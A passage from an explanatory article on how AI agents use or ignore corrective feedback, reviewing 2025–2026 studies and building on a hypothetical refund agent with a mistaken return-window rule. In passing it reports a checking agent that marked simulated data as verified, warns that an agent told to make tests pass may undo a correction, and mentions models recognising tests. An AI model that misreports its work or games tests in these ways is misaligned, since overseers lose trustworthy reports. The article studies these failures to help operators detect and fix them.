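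*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models use near-ideal feedback. A solver model tried a problem. If it failed, a helper that had the correct answer, and sometimes the full solution, explained the error without giving the answer away. The solver then tried again, for up to ten rounds. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and the problems ranged from trivia to competition maths.

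The researchers compared each solver with a target, the accuracy it would have reached by using all the sound feedback it received. Even the best models finished 15–25% below the target on AIME, a maths competition, and 3–8% below it on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two wrong options, although they could have found the right one by elimination. Feedback with explanations still helped a great deal. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with such feedback, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

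Models are more likely to resist correction when they are more confident. Jiang and colleagues first reported that they had ruled out overconfidence as a cause, but they reversed this in the final version of their paper, using a measure called semantic entropy. Semantic entropy is low when a model that is asked the same question several times keeps giving answers with the same meaning. Models resisted correction more often on questions where it was low. Operators should therefore expect an agent's most confident beliefs to last longest, even when the feedback against them is excellent.

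These problems are harder than most corrections in deployment. Because the feedback withheld the answer, the solver had to work out a better solution, and some failures may reflect a lack of ability, whereas the refund agent only has to copy "60 days" from a complaint. The models also date from early 2025 or before. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports higher correction rates for models that revised deliberately damaged answers. With feedback, a large model fixed the problem in 95.6% of cases and a small one in 77.9%. But the large model fixed 86.3% without feedback, so most of its success didn't depend on using it. On more natural examples, 11% of problems remained after the large model received feedback, and 47% remained after the small one did.

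### Why failed and successful runs give opposite impressions

Question-and-answer tests show the model the correction directly, but in a long task the contrary evidence may be one line in a tool's output. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude, a language model, to read 95 failed runs by teams of agents. All but seven came from Who&When, the benchmark for tracing failures to a step. For each run, Claude identified the earliest error that led to the failure, looked for evidence against it that appeared before the run ended, and recorded what the agents did with that evidence.

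Contrary evidence appeared in 68 runs, or 72%. Agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but continued without acting on it. These 60 runs are 88% of the 68. In one of them, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Delayed evidence can't explain many of these failures, because in 32 runs the evidence was already available when the error occurred.

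Agents responded to some sign of trouble in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the agents repeated the same loop in a different form. A change of plan therefore doesn't show an operator that the agent has taken in the contrary evidence.

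No person checked a sample of Claude's readings. The only outside comparison is with the benchmark's human labels for the decisive mistake. In 59% of 88 runs, the labeled mistake was within one step of the error Claude identified. The teams also didn't always have a full chance to recover. In 16 runs, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

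A larger problem is that every run in the study failed. Suppose an agent sees evidence against a false belief in 1,000 runs and uses it in 900. It succeeds in 99% of the runs where it uses the evidence and 10% of those where it doesn't.

| Runs studied | Number | Evidence used | Evidence ignored | Share ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Failed | 99 | 9 | 90 | 91% |
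| Successful | 901 | 891 | 10 | 1% |

An agent that uses evidence nine times out of ten can therefore seem to ignore it almost always in a study of failures. The 88% figure shows that unused evidence is common in failures, so it is worth looking for after an incident, but the figure does not estimate how often agents ignore evidence in general.

Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, studied mostly successful runs of ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which players must discover both the rules and the goal by acting. In 119 successful runs by language-model agents, they found 593 wrong conclusions about the rules, of which the agents later corrected 451 (76%). People who thought aloud while playing reached 15 wrong conclusions in 144 successful runs and corrected 11 (73%). One player believed that a shape had to enter another before its length could change,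 then found that clicking its white end was enough.

These rates leave out runs in which a wrong belief stopped the player from winning. The remaining 24% of the agents' errors presumably include some that didn't matter, since the agents won anyway. The human rate is based on only 15 errors, so the true share could be anywhere from about half to nine-tenths.

The agents had about five recorded errors per run, while people had about one for every ten runs. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because agents write their beliefs down as explicit claims in reasoning, code and notes, while people voice only some of their thoughts. Failed attempts at a goal are easier to observe, and agents recovered from 89% of them, compared with 91% for people.

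These games also make mistaken beliefs easier to correct, because each action immediately changes what is on the screen. The agents ran inside software that helped them remember what they had seen or test their rules against it. The results are good evidence that, under these conditions, capable models can revise false beliefs many times in one task.

### Evidence that agents see but don't use

A fairer estimate requires planting a piece of information and counting every run. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to find it. They gave gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and trained versions of Command A Reasoning ten attempts at each task, and counted separately how often the agent saw the solution and how often it opened, ran or requested it.

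| Benchmark | Type of task | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Everyday tasks in simulated apps | Over 90% | Under 7% |

In AppWorld, the help text stated that a command returned the complete solution to the task. This text appeared in 97.5% of gpt-oss-120b's runs, and the model used the command in 0.5%.

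The agent's set-up greatly affected whether it used a solution it had discovered. On Terminal-Bench, raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of discovered solutions it used from 18% to 46%. On SWE-Bench Verified, giving agents a file-editing tool as well as the command line made them more successful overall but less likely to use the solution. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with a dedicated tool start using that tool straight away instead of looking around first. Instructions to investigate every file they found also helped, but even with the best settings, agents still ignored the solution in most runs.

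A planted solution differs from contrary evidence because an agent can ignore it without holding a false belief. The agent may have a good plan of its own, or may consider using the file cheating. The experiment therefore measures whether agents follow up unexpected information, which they need to do before they can correct a belief. Its method still carries over to deployment, where the remedy depends on whether the agent saw the evidence. An operator can help an agent that never sees the evidence by moving the evidence, but an agent that sees it and carries on needs a different remedy.

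### How many steps current models need after a change

The simplest test of adaptation gives a player two options, one of which always gives a reward, and then swaps them without warning. The first missing reward is enough to show that they have been swapped. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) reports that people typically make this one unavoidable error and then switch at once, while macaques adjust over several more trials. Tests for AI agents are more complicated, so one error is a lower limit for them rather than a fair standard.

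*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes giving up an old belief from finding the correct new one. Agents had 28 tools with meaningless names and had to learn by trial what each did. Between tasks, the benchmark swapped the functions of seven names without telling the agents. Gemini 3.5 Flash called outdated names an average of 0.93 times per task, Claude Sonnet 5 2.33 times and Qwen 3.6 27B 3.67 times.

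Sonnet 5 completed every task with or without the exchanges, but they raised the number of actions it needed for five tasks from 116 to 194. That is about 19 extra actions for each of the four exchanges. Repeated calls to old names account for far fewer than that, and most of the delay came from searching for the missing tools. When a familiar name runs a different known tool, an agent can search faster by calling that tool's old name next, and repeating this until it finds the missing tool. This takes at most six extra calls, provided the agent has already learned all 28 tools. Sonnet 5 had tried only about 22 by the end of the first task, and the agents generally didn't discover the method.

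Random faults make it harder for an agent to know when to give up a belief, because it can't tell from a single failed call whether the call hit a fault or something has changed. Retrying helps after a fault but hurts after a change. When 15% of valid calls timed out at random, the right response was to retry. Sonnet 5 did so immediately after 72% of these faults, while the small model GPT-OSS 20B never did. When Toh and colleagues combined random faults, exchanged names and short deadlines, Sonnet 5's calls to outdated names rose to 5.32 per task and it never completed all five tasks.

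Some agents settle into a routine instead. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools and changed which group worked up to three times in a 90-turn session, without telling the agents. For comparison, other branches of the same session continued without a change. When the change was to a group that had never worked before, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite didn't call that group in 57% of turns, and GPT-5.5 didn't in 13%. GPT-5.5 often called several groups at once, so it got the work done but wasted many calls.

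Ye then added a short instruction to reuse the last tool that worked and to switch after a failure. Ye scores how consistently an agent uses the working group, with a maximum of 1. The instruction raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but Flash-Lite and MiMo-V2.5 hardly improved. The instruction could do harm where tools fail at random, because following it means switching after every failure.

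Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested changes more like those in deployment. They started from command-line tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve and broke one assumption behind a solution, for example by making a folder read-only. On 140 pairs of original and changed tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%, and GPT-5.5's fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. The three models that adapted best used only 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on the changed tasks than on the originals. Three that adapted poorly used less than one extra turn, often repeating the failed approach and then stopping early.

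The difference between strong and weak models came after they had recognised the problem.

| Share of runs on changed tasks in which the agent | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised its approach | 77.5% | 47.1% |

Telling the agents about the change at the start recovered an average of 72% of the lost success, so most of the loss came from having to discover and diagnose the change during the task. The comparison probably favors GPT-5.5, because the researchers kept only changes that it had overcome at least once and also used it to label the runs.

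Fewer agents fully recover when the evidence consists mainly of scores. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), agents choose one of four actions in each case. A hidden rule determines the right choice, and agents can investigate it by testing invented cases. The rule then changes without notice. One factor stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third reverses its effect. The six models that had learned something, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, immediately lost an average of 26.9 points on a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100. Over the last two batches of cases, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

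In 36% of the episodes where the comparison was possible, the agent described the same rule before and after the change. Agents were also more likely to miss a reversal than a replaced factor. The refund agent's problem resembles a reversal, since the age of a purchase still matters but now leads to a different decision. Making agents test more cases raised the average number of tests from 34 to 54, but scores fell slightly, so the agents' choice of tests was probably a weakness. By default, the benchmark hides the agent's past cases and choices. Showing them raised scores by 9.4 points on average, so a deployed agent with good records should do better.

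Some experiments suggest that agents can be slow to correct a mistaken model because they hold on to false beliefs after seeing contrary evidence. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) measured the beliefs of agents in simulated physical environments before an action, after it, and after its result. The agents formed a strong false belief as soon as they acted, and the contrary result barely weakened it. In an example from *EvoBelief* (2026), an agent unlocked a door, saw that it was still closed, and spent all its remaining steps trying to walk through it. When software turned the agent's beliefs into explicit rules and tested them, the agent dropped one refuted rule about doors within three decisions.

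In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models chose experiments in batches, and the first results overwrote most of their prior beliefs. This may be because learning from results was the whole task. The refund agent's task, by contrast, is to decide requests, and it may treat a complaint about an earlier decision as a distraction from the next one.

### Believing false feedback

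An operator could make an agent change its behaviour faster by telling it to trust all the information it receives, but the agent would then also act on wrong information. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran the same agents with a search tool that returned correct pages, no evidence or wrong pages. The table gives scores out of 100 on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages.

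| What the search tool returned | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pages | 44.8 | 65.8 |
| No evidence | 22.3 | 52.7 |
| Wrong pages every time | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Both models did much worse with persistently wrong pages than with no pages. GPT-4o's performance fell partly because it kept searching, using an average of 7.8 of its eight permitted steps. The calculator test is clearer evidence of misplaced trust. Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% of school maths problems with a working calculator, 52% without the calculator's results, and 14% when the calculator returned wrong numbers, which were typically off by about 10%.

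A single false result lowered scores much less when correct ones followed. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 when only the first search was wrong. The model expressed more uncertainty in runs that failed, but it still followed the false evidence. Warning the agents that tools might be unreliable helped only a little. These are older models, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

Rejecting false evidence also leaves the agent with whatever it believed before. Zhang, Wan and colleagues tried accepting a search result only if repeated searches agreed. This sometimes helped Qwen2.5-7B but hurt Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 2.9 when answering from its own knowledge. The refund agent can do better by opening the policy page.

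Bayes' rule shows why it should. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the retailer has just extended the return window for clothing to 60 days. Suppose also that half of refused customers would mention the 60-day rule in their complaints if it existed, and one in 100 would claim it falsely if it didn't. A message that mentions 60 days is then 50 times as likely after a change as without one, but the first such message raises the probability of a change only to about 5%. A second raises it to 71% and a third to 99%, if the customers write independently. The agent therefore shouldn't change its rule after one message, but it shouldn't ignore ten either. It can settle the question with little effort by opening the policy page after the first message.

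### Planting a contradiction on purpose

An operator can measure both faults with a copy of the agent that cannot issue real refunds. The copy needs the same model, instructions, memory and tools as the deployed agent.

1. Send the copy several requests for jackets bought 31 to 60 days ago and confirm that it refuses them.
2. Change the copy's policy page to 60 days. In a separate run, tell the agent about the change and check that it then approves the jackets. If it doesn't, something other than uptake is preventing the correction.
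3. Start again without telling the agent. Put the contradiction where it would normally appear, such as a customer's reply that quotes the new policy, and then send 50 requests, of which every fifth is for such a jacket.
4. Record when the message enters the agent's context, when the agent first mentions it, when it first opens the policy page and when it first approves a jacket. Count the jackets it wrongly refuses in between, and check that it doesn't return to the old rule after one exception.
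5. Repeat with the same message but leave the policy page at 30 days. The agent should now keep refusing, preferably after opening the page.
6. Repeat with no message and no change, to see how often its decisions vary by chance.

The true and false messages have to look alike, or the agent may pass by reacting to the wording. The table shows how an operator might read three invented sets of results, with 20 runs of each kind.

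| Approves jackets after a true message | Approves jackets after a false message | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 runs | 1 of 20 | The agent checks what customers tell it |
| 19 of 20 runs | 17 of 20 | The agent believes what customers tell it |
| 2 of 20 runs | 1 of 20 | The agent ignores what customers tell it |

An operator who tested only true messages would give the first two agents the same mark.

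The operator should fix the number of requests in advance and count every run, including those that crash. Averaging only the runs in which the agent changed its behaviour would leave out the failures. It is better to report the median number of steps before the agent changes, counting a run with no change as longer than the step limit, along with the share of runs in which it never changed. Even if the agent changes in all 20 runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%, and it takes 60 runs without a failure to lower that upper bound to 5%.

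The operator should also test more than one belief, planting contradictions to beliefs from the agent's instructions, its memory and its training. Confident beliefs resist correction more, and in the *Epistemic Traps* experiments, models kept acting on false statements in their system prompts. The agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Ye searched the agents' written reasoning for mentions of a benchmark, test or experiment and found none in 35,095 passages from DeepSeek V4 Pro and 37 in 44,240 from MiMo-V2.5. An operator can run the same search, although a model may recognise a test without writing it down.

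The step count then replaces the guess in the correction-time table. If the refund agent typically needs six complaints before it changes its rule and four arrive each day, uptake takes a day and a half instead of ten minutes. If the agent never changes its rule in one run out of ten, the operator has to rely on the review interval instead of uptake to limit how long a mistake lasts.

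## Making feedback richer and more frequent

An operator can shorten most of the delays in correcting a mistaken model by changing what feedback the agent gets and how often. The table lists four options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Option | Waits it shortens most | What the retailer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Full error messages | Enough evidence, uptake | A small change to the software around the agent |
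| Tests after each change | First test, first result | Sample requests with known answers |
| Scores for intermediate steps | First result, enough evidence | A record of each step and a way to check it |
| Scheduled probes | First test, first result | The same samples, run every day and kept up to date |

### Full error messages

When the refund agent's payment software reports a failure, the connection may have timed out, the order number may be wrong, or the agent may lack permission. The agent should try again in the first case, change its request in the second, and stop in the third. It can't tell which to do from a bare "refund failed", but it usually can from the software's original message, and passing that message on takes almost no extra work.

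How an error message reaches the model also affects whether the model acts on it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) compares how models respond when the same error is left in a tool's output, restated in a note from the surrounding software, or placed in a new user message. When a temporary fault appeared only in the tool's output, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters retried the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did. A software layer that changed how errors were delivered improved recovery from explicit errors on one benchmark but had no measurable effect on another, so an operator should test it on their own agent first.

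Keeping an error and its solution in the context may help an agent recover from later errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines 613 pairs of errors within the same task. Agents recovered from 76% of later errors when the earlier one was of the same type, and from 47.5% when it was of a different type. Part of the difference may arise because some types are easier to recover from. Agents that made only a partial recovery completed their tasks about as rarely as those that didn't recover at all.

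### Tests after each change

A test runs the agent, or something it has made, on a case with a known answer. Suppose a coding agent makes ten edits and then runs its tests once. If they fail, any of the ten edits could be responsible, and finding the faulty one by repeated halving takes up to four more runs. By then, later edits may depend on it. Running the tests after each edit identifies the faulty edit immediately. If the full set of tests is slow, the agent can run a few quick ones after every edit and the rest less often.

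For the refund agent, a change means a new version of the model or any edit to the return policy or the agent's instructions or memory. Two sample requests for each product category, one on day 20 and one on day 45, show which of the three possible return windows the agent is applying. It refuses both if it applies a 14-day window, approves only the first if it applies a 30-day window, and approves both if it applies a 60-day window. Testing ten categories takes 20 requests, a tenth of what the agent handles in a day.

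If saving the new return policy had automatically started these tests, they would have exposed both mistakes within minutes. The agent would have refused the jacket on day 45 and approved the headphones on day 20, and no customer would have had to complain. The retailer would still have had to wait for a manager to approve the repair.

### Scores for intermediate steps

A verdict on a refund covers only the final decision. Step-level scoring also checks whether the agent identified the right category, calculated the age of the purchase correctly and applied the right refund window. If the agent records the window it used for each request, a simple program can compare it with the published policy. The program would detect the first wrongly approved headphone refund within seconds.

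Steps that involve judgement are harder to score, so developers often train a separate model, called a process reward model, to score them, which adds to the cost. Models may also learn more from written comments than from step scores. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on 4,000 problems with step-by-step critiques, and it scored 84.2% on the MATH-500 benchmark. The same starting model scored 81.4% after another team trained it on 46,000 problems with intermediate rewards. The two projects differed in other ways, so the critiques may not explain the whole gap.

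### Scheduled probes

Tests that follow a change depend on someone or something noticing the change. To avoid relying on this, the agent can use a scheduled probe, an action it takes at set times only to get information, like the revealing action in a feedback graph. The retailer could run its 20 sample requests every morning on a copy of the agent that can't issue refunds, and compare the decisions with that day's policy. Unlike a daily check of the agent's memory, this also shows whether the agent applies what is in its memory.

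Probes are most useful for beliefs that the agent's ordinary work rarely tests. If one customer a month asks for a refund to a gift card, the agent could miss a change in the gift-card software for weeks. Refunding one cent to a test gift card every Monday would reveal the change after three and a half days on average. A probe would add almost nothing for ordinary card refunds, because the agent already issues them many times a day.

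The operator should label probes in the records so that they don't affect the measured error rate or enter the agent's memory as real cases. Somebody also has to update the samples when the retailer adds a product category, which is the main long-term maintenance burden.

### Self-Distillation Policy Optimization

The options so far leave the model's weights alone. Developers who retrain their models, as Cursor does with Composer, can also use rich feedback to reduce the number of attempts needed to remove a mistake from the weights. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a method for this called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. It works as follows:

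1. The model attempts a task several times.
2. The environment returns feedback on each attempt, such as an error message with the line number and the input that caused the failure.
3. The same model receives the task again with this feedback in its context. It doesn't write a new answer, but calculates how probable each token of its earlier attempt is now.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that, without the feedback, the model's probabilities move towards those it gave with the feedback.

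In the third step the model acts as its own teacher. The score for the token $y_t$ in the original attempt is

$$A_t = \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives the token, $x$ is the task, $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ is the text before the token. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and its code uses `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is "Don't include n." If the model first gave the "+ 1" a probability of 0.9 and now gives it 0.1, the score is $\ln(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.2$. The scores for most other tokens stay near zero, so training mainly changes the part that was wrong. The method also scores likely alternatives at each position, which teaches the model what to write instead.

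GRPO, the reward-only method that compares each attempt with its group's average, gives every token in an attempt the same score. SDPO needs only a second pass over the existing text, with no extra attempts. But the teacher has to change slowly. When Hübotter and colleagues used the latest weights for the teacher, with no limit on how fast it changed, the best accuracy fell from about 50% to 36% and training eventually broke down.

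On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated attempts. A version that averaged the token scores into one number per attempt still outperformed GRPO, so some of the gain came from the feedback itself rather than from scoring each token separately.

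SDPO can also help when the environment returns only a score. If one attempt in a group succeeds, the method gives it to the teacher as feedback on the failed ones. SDPO averaged 70.2% accuracy this way across four science subjects and a tool-use task, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. If every attempt fails and the environment returns no text, the teacher adds no information.

### Does the improvement carry over to new problems?

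The LiveCodeBench result is weaker evidence than it appears because Hübotter and colleagues trained and evaluated the model on the same problems, hiding only half of each problem's test cases during training. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) pointed this out in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* and repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and evaluation.

| Model | Change on new problems with GRPO | Change on new problems with SDPO |
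|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 points | −2.5 points |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 points | −0.5 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 points | −9.9 points |

On the training problems, SDPO improved faster at first, but GRPO overtook it on both Qwen models after about 160 training steps. On the science and tool-use tasks, the two methods finished with similar average accuracy on the subject used for training. Training on one science subject with SDPO lowered accuracy on the other tasks by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

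The 48.8% therefore shows how quickly a model can learn to solve particular problems, which may be what a developer needs to fix a known mistake. But the developer should check that the fix hasn't damaged the model's other abilities.

A separate experiment by Hübotter and colleagues avoids this objection because its only aim was to solve each problem once. They selected nine very hard problems, on which the original model had less than a 3% chance of succeeding even once in 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53% of runs, compared with 42% for repeated independent attempts and 36% for a model that kept the feedback in its context. SDPO's model could learn from error messages before its first success, which a pass-or-fail score would not have allowed.

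### Learning from critics and stronger teachers

Feedback from the environment doesn't always include the reason for a failure, so other methods get explanations from a critic or a better model. These methods differ mainly in what they require.

| Method | What the model learns from | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO | Its own judgement after seeing feedback | Error text or a successful attempt, and a model able to use it |
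| Reinforcement learning from text feedback | A critic's comments and its own revised answers | A critic during training, and a score |
| Distributional DAgger | What a teacher would do at each point in the model's own attempts | A teacher, which can be a person or a closed model |
| On-policy distillation | A stronger model's probability for each token | Access to those probabilities and a compatible teacher |

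In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a large model criticise Llama-3.1-8B's first answers, and Llama then tried again. One version of their method trains Llama to give the improved answer on its first attempt, without the critique. The other trains it to predict the critique as well as to answer. On a set of logic puzzles, GRPO raised first-attempt accuracy from 6% to 37%, while the two versions raised it to 80% and 88%. The gains on competition maths were only a few points.

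When the model was simply rewarded for both attempts, it scored 35% on the puzzles, no better than with GRPO. The model can learn to revise well after a critique without learning to avoid the mistake. Replacing the critique with "correct" or "incorrect" also made the method that learns from improved answers less accurate.

Predicting feedback can help even without a score. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to predict what a tool or simulated customer would return, alongside a form of self-distillation. In a simulated retail customer-service task with up to four attempts allowed, Qwen3-8B trained this way succeeded 4.1 percentage points more often than with GRPO and 6.4 points more than with SDPO. The retail task is the closest of these tests to the refund agent's work.

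In DAgger, an older method, a learner acts and an expert shows what to do in the situations it reaches. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) adapts this method to language models. The teacher can supply probabilities or just sample answers, and the adapted version also assigns credit to early choices for their later effects.

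Agrawal and colleagues prove that learning from a better teacher with SDPO's objective can make a model worse. Suppose three actions earn rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The model chooses them with probabilities 10%, 50% and 40%, for an average reward of 0.35, and its teacher with 40%, 1% and 59%, for 0.405. SDPO's objective compares logarithms of probabilities, so it responds mainly to the middle action, which the model chooses 50 times as often as the teacher. In an idealised small update, 73% of the probability taken from that action goes to the worst action and 27% to the best, so the average reward falls. Agrawal and colleagues' objective moves the model's probabilities directly towards the teacher's, so 61% goes to the best action and the average reward rises.

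On LiveCodeBench their method scored 48.2%, compared with 46.7% for SDPO and 40.5% for GRPO. They followed SDPO's set-up, so this small lead doesn't show that the method works better on new problems. Their maths experiment is better evidence. They trained models on 738 problems that a smaller model had failed to solve in 512 attempts each, using the correct solutions as feedback, and tested them on separate competitions. GRPO made no difference, but the new method improved most scores.

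On-policy distillation needs a stronger model to grade every token of a weaker model's own attempts. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports that the method matched an earlier result with a fraction of the compute used by reinforcement learning. McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that it took 1,800 GPU hours instead of 17,920 to reach 70% on a maths competition.

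In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the most capable teacher tested was the least effective. A better predictor of effectiveness was whether the teacher gave higher probabilities to tokens in the student's correct attempts than to tokens in its incorrect ones. A developer can measure this before training starts.

### Scores that reward the wrong thing

More frequent scores can train an agent to do the wrong thing faster. In *Keep Policy Gradient in Charge*, Ding, Xin and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) used SDPO to train an airline customer-service agent. Its success rate rose from 69% to 92% on questions that needed only information, but fell from 27% to zero on bookings, cancellations and other changes. The agent had stopped using its tools, probably because the teacher favoured direct answers, though Ding and colleagues say their audit doesn't prove this.

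The problem was clear in the logs, where the average number of tool calls in a successful run fell from 2.5 to zero and results for the two kinds of task moved in opposite directions. An operator should therefore track success separately for each kind of task and look for step scores that rise without an improvement in verified outcomes. For example, if an operator rewrites the refund agent's instructions until it always opens the policy page, the agent may open the page and ignore its contents.

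The remedy is to encourage or discourage each attempt according to its verified outcome. Ding and colleagues use the token-level comparison only to give some tokens up to twice the weight of others. Their agent kept using its tools and succeeded 61.5% of the time on average, slightly more than the 58.3% for an agent trained with GRPO. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) describes an approach that uses SDPO only for failed attempts and ordinary reward training for successful ones.

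### Noisy critics

A critic can be useful even if it is often wrong, provided something else checks the result. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, only 60% of the step-by-step critiques were valid. They still helped the model solve 55% of the problems it had consistently failed, compared with 7% when it learned only that its answer was wrong. Training gave priority to revisions that scored as correct.

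Without such a check, false criticism can outnumber true criticism. Suppose a second model flags 90% of the refund agent's wrong decisions and 10% of its right ones. If the agent gets 6% of decisions wrong, the second model flags about 30 a day, and only 11 of those are wrong. If the agent revised every flagged decision, it would ruin more decisions than it fixed. In the logs, the agent would often change correct answers to wrong ones or switch back and forth between two answers.

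The operator can give the critic 100 decisions with known answers and count how many correct and incorrect ones it flags. A flag, like a customer's complaint, should only prompt the agent to open the policy page. In training, a useful control is to shuffle the feedback so that each attempt gets comments meant for another. Adhinarta and colleagues applied this control to a method that shows the teacher a reference solution. Showing the teacher a solution to a different problem, or no solution, usually worked about as well, so the solution's content couldn't explain the improvement.

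### Tests that share the agent's mistake

If the refund agent writes its own tests, they will require it to refuse a refund for a jacket on day 45. The tests will pass every day while customers complain. They will fail as soon as someone corrects the agent, and an agent told to make all tests pass may undo the correction.

Tests may have the wrong expected answers if they all pass while complaints or audit errors are rising, or if one fails only after a verified repair. The operator should take the expected answers from the published policy and record where each one came from.

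New tests can miss a problem if they are too similar to the old ones. When Adhinarta and colleagues tested SDPO on LiveCodeBench using hidden test cases for the problems it had trained on, it kept 76–91% of its improvement. The decline in its general ability showed up only on new problems. The retailer should likewise test the agent on some products and times since purchase that nobody used when adjusting it.

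### Feedback too long to use

A full error message doesn't have to include the whole log. A long output can make the useful line hard to find or push earlier instructions out of the context. Signs of this in the agent's own logs are inputs close to the context limit, error messages cut off in the middle, or an agent that repeats a call after receiving the reason it failed.

Old attempts are often the best thing to remove from a model's input. In the experiment on hard programming problems, a model that kept only the feedback from its earlier attempts did significantly better than one that also kept the attempts themselves. Similarly, when Hübotter and colleagues had SDPO's teacher write new answers, adding the original attempt to its input raised the share of answers that produced the same result as before from 10% to 30%.

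Some kinds of feedback also suit training better than others. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, lists error output and critiques that rewrite only the wrong steps as helpful, but full solutions as harmful to models that reason at length. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) finds that such token-level feedback can weaken these models' ability to explore different approaches.

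For a deployed agent, the software can start each error message with the type of error, its location and the input that caused it, and save the full log in a file the agent can open. For the refund agent, "Policy check failed: headphones, day 20, applied 30 days, published limit 14 days" is enough to identify the mistake.

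## Repairing the belief and what was built on it

Suppose someone corrects the refund agent's policy note 10 days after the change. By then the agent has made 80 extra wrong decisions. If these divide evenly, 40 customers are still owed refunds for clothing and 40 have received refunds for electronics returned too late. The agent also saved a summary on day 7, still in its memory, which gives the return window as 30 days for everything and lists customers who "keep making late claims". If the agent follows this summary for a quarter of the affected requests, it will still make two extra mistakes a day.

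Correcting the note is therefore only part of the repair. A full repair has four steps:

1. Identify the false belief and every place that stores it.
2. Withdraw the plans and notes that rest on it.
3. Correct its effects in the outside world.
4. Store the correction where later sessions will find it.

The order matters because an agent that starts reversing decisions before the second step may still consult the old summary. Until the repair is complete, the operator can send the supervisor clothing requests between day 31 and day 60, and electronics requests between day 15 and day 30.

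### Finding every copy of the belief

The mistake that someone notices is usually narrower than the belief behind it. If an agent wrongly refuses a jacket return, it may have misread one receipt, or it may have the wrong return window for clothing or for several categories. The same belief may also be stored in more than one record. Of the 150 test cases in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), 22 contain two or three faulty records, and the faults include old records that remained after an update and summaries that no longer matched their source. The researchers planted these faults, so the cases don't show how common such faults are.

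Replacing a false record is better than deleting it. In *StateWise* (2026), agents reached the right outcome in 80.7% of cases with the correct record in memory and in 45.3% with the record removed. Removing the record was only modestly better than leaving a false one in place.

One update may also fix only part of the problem. An agent in *KEEPER* (2026) had a memory of being in a bathroom with a pot of some unknown substance, when it was in a kitchen with an empty pot. It corrected the room but not the pot, and later got the room wrong again. The operator should therefore check the clothing and electronics windows separately.

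### Withdrawing what rests on it

Some notes depend on a false belief without mentioning it. Searching the refund agent's memory for "30 days" would find the first line of the summary but not a separate copy of the summary's list of late claimants.

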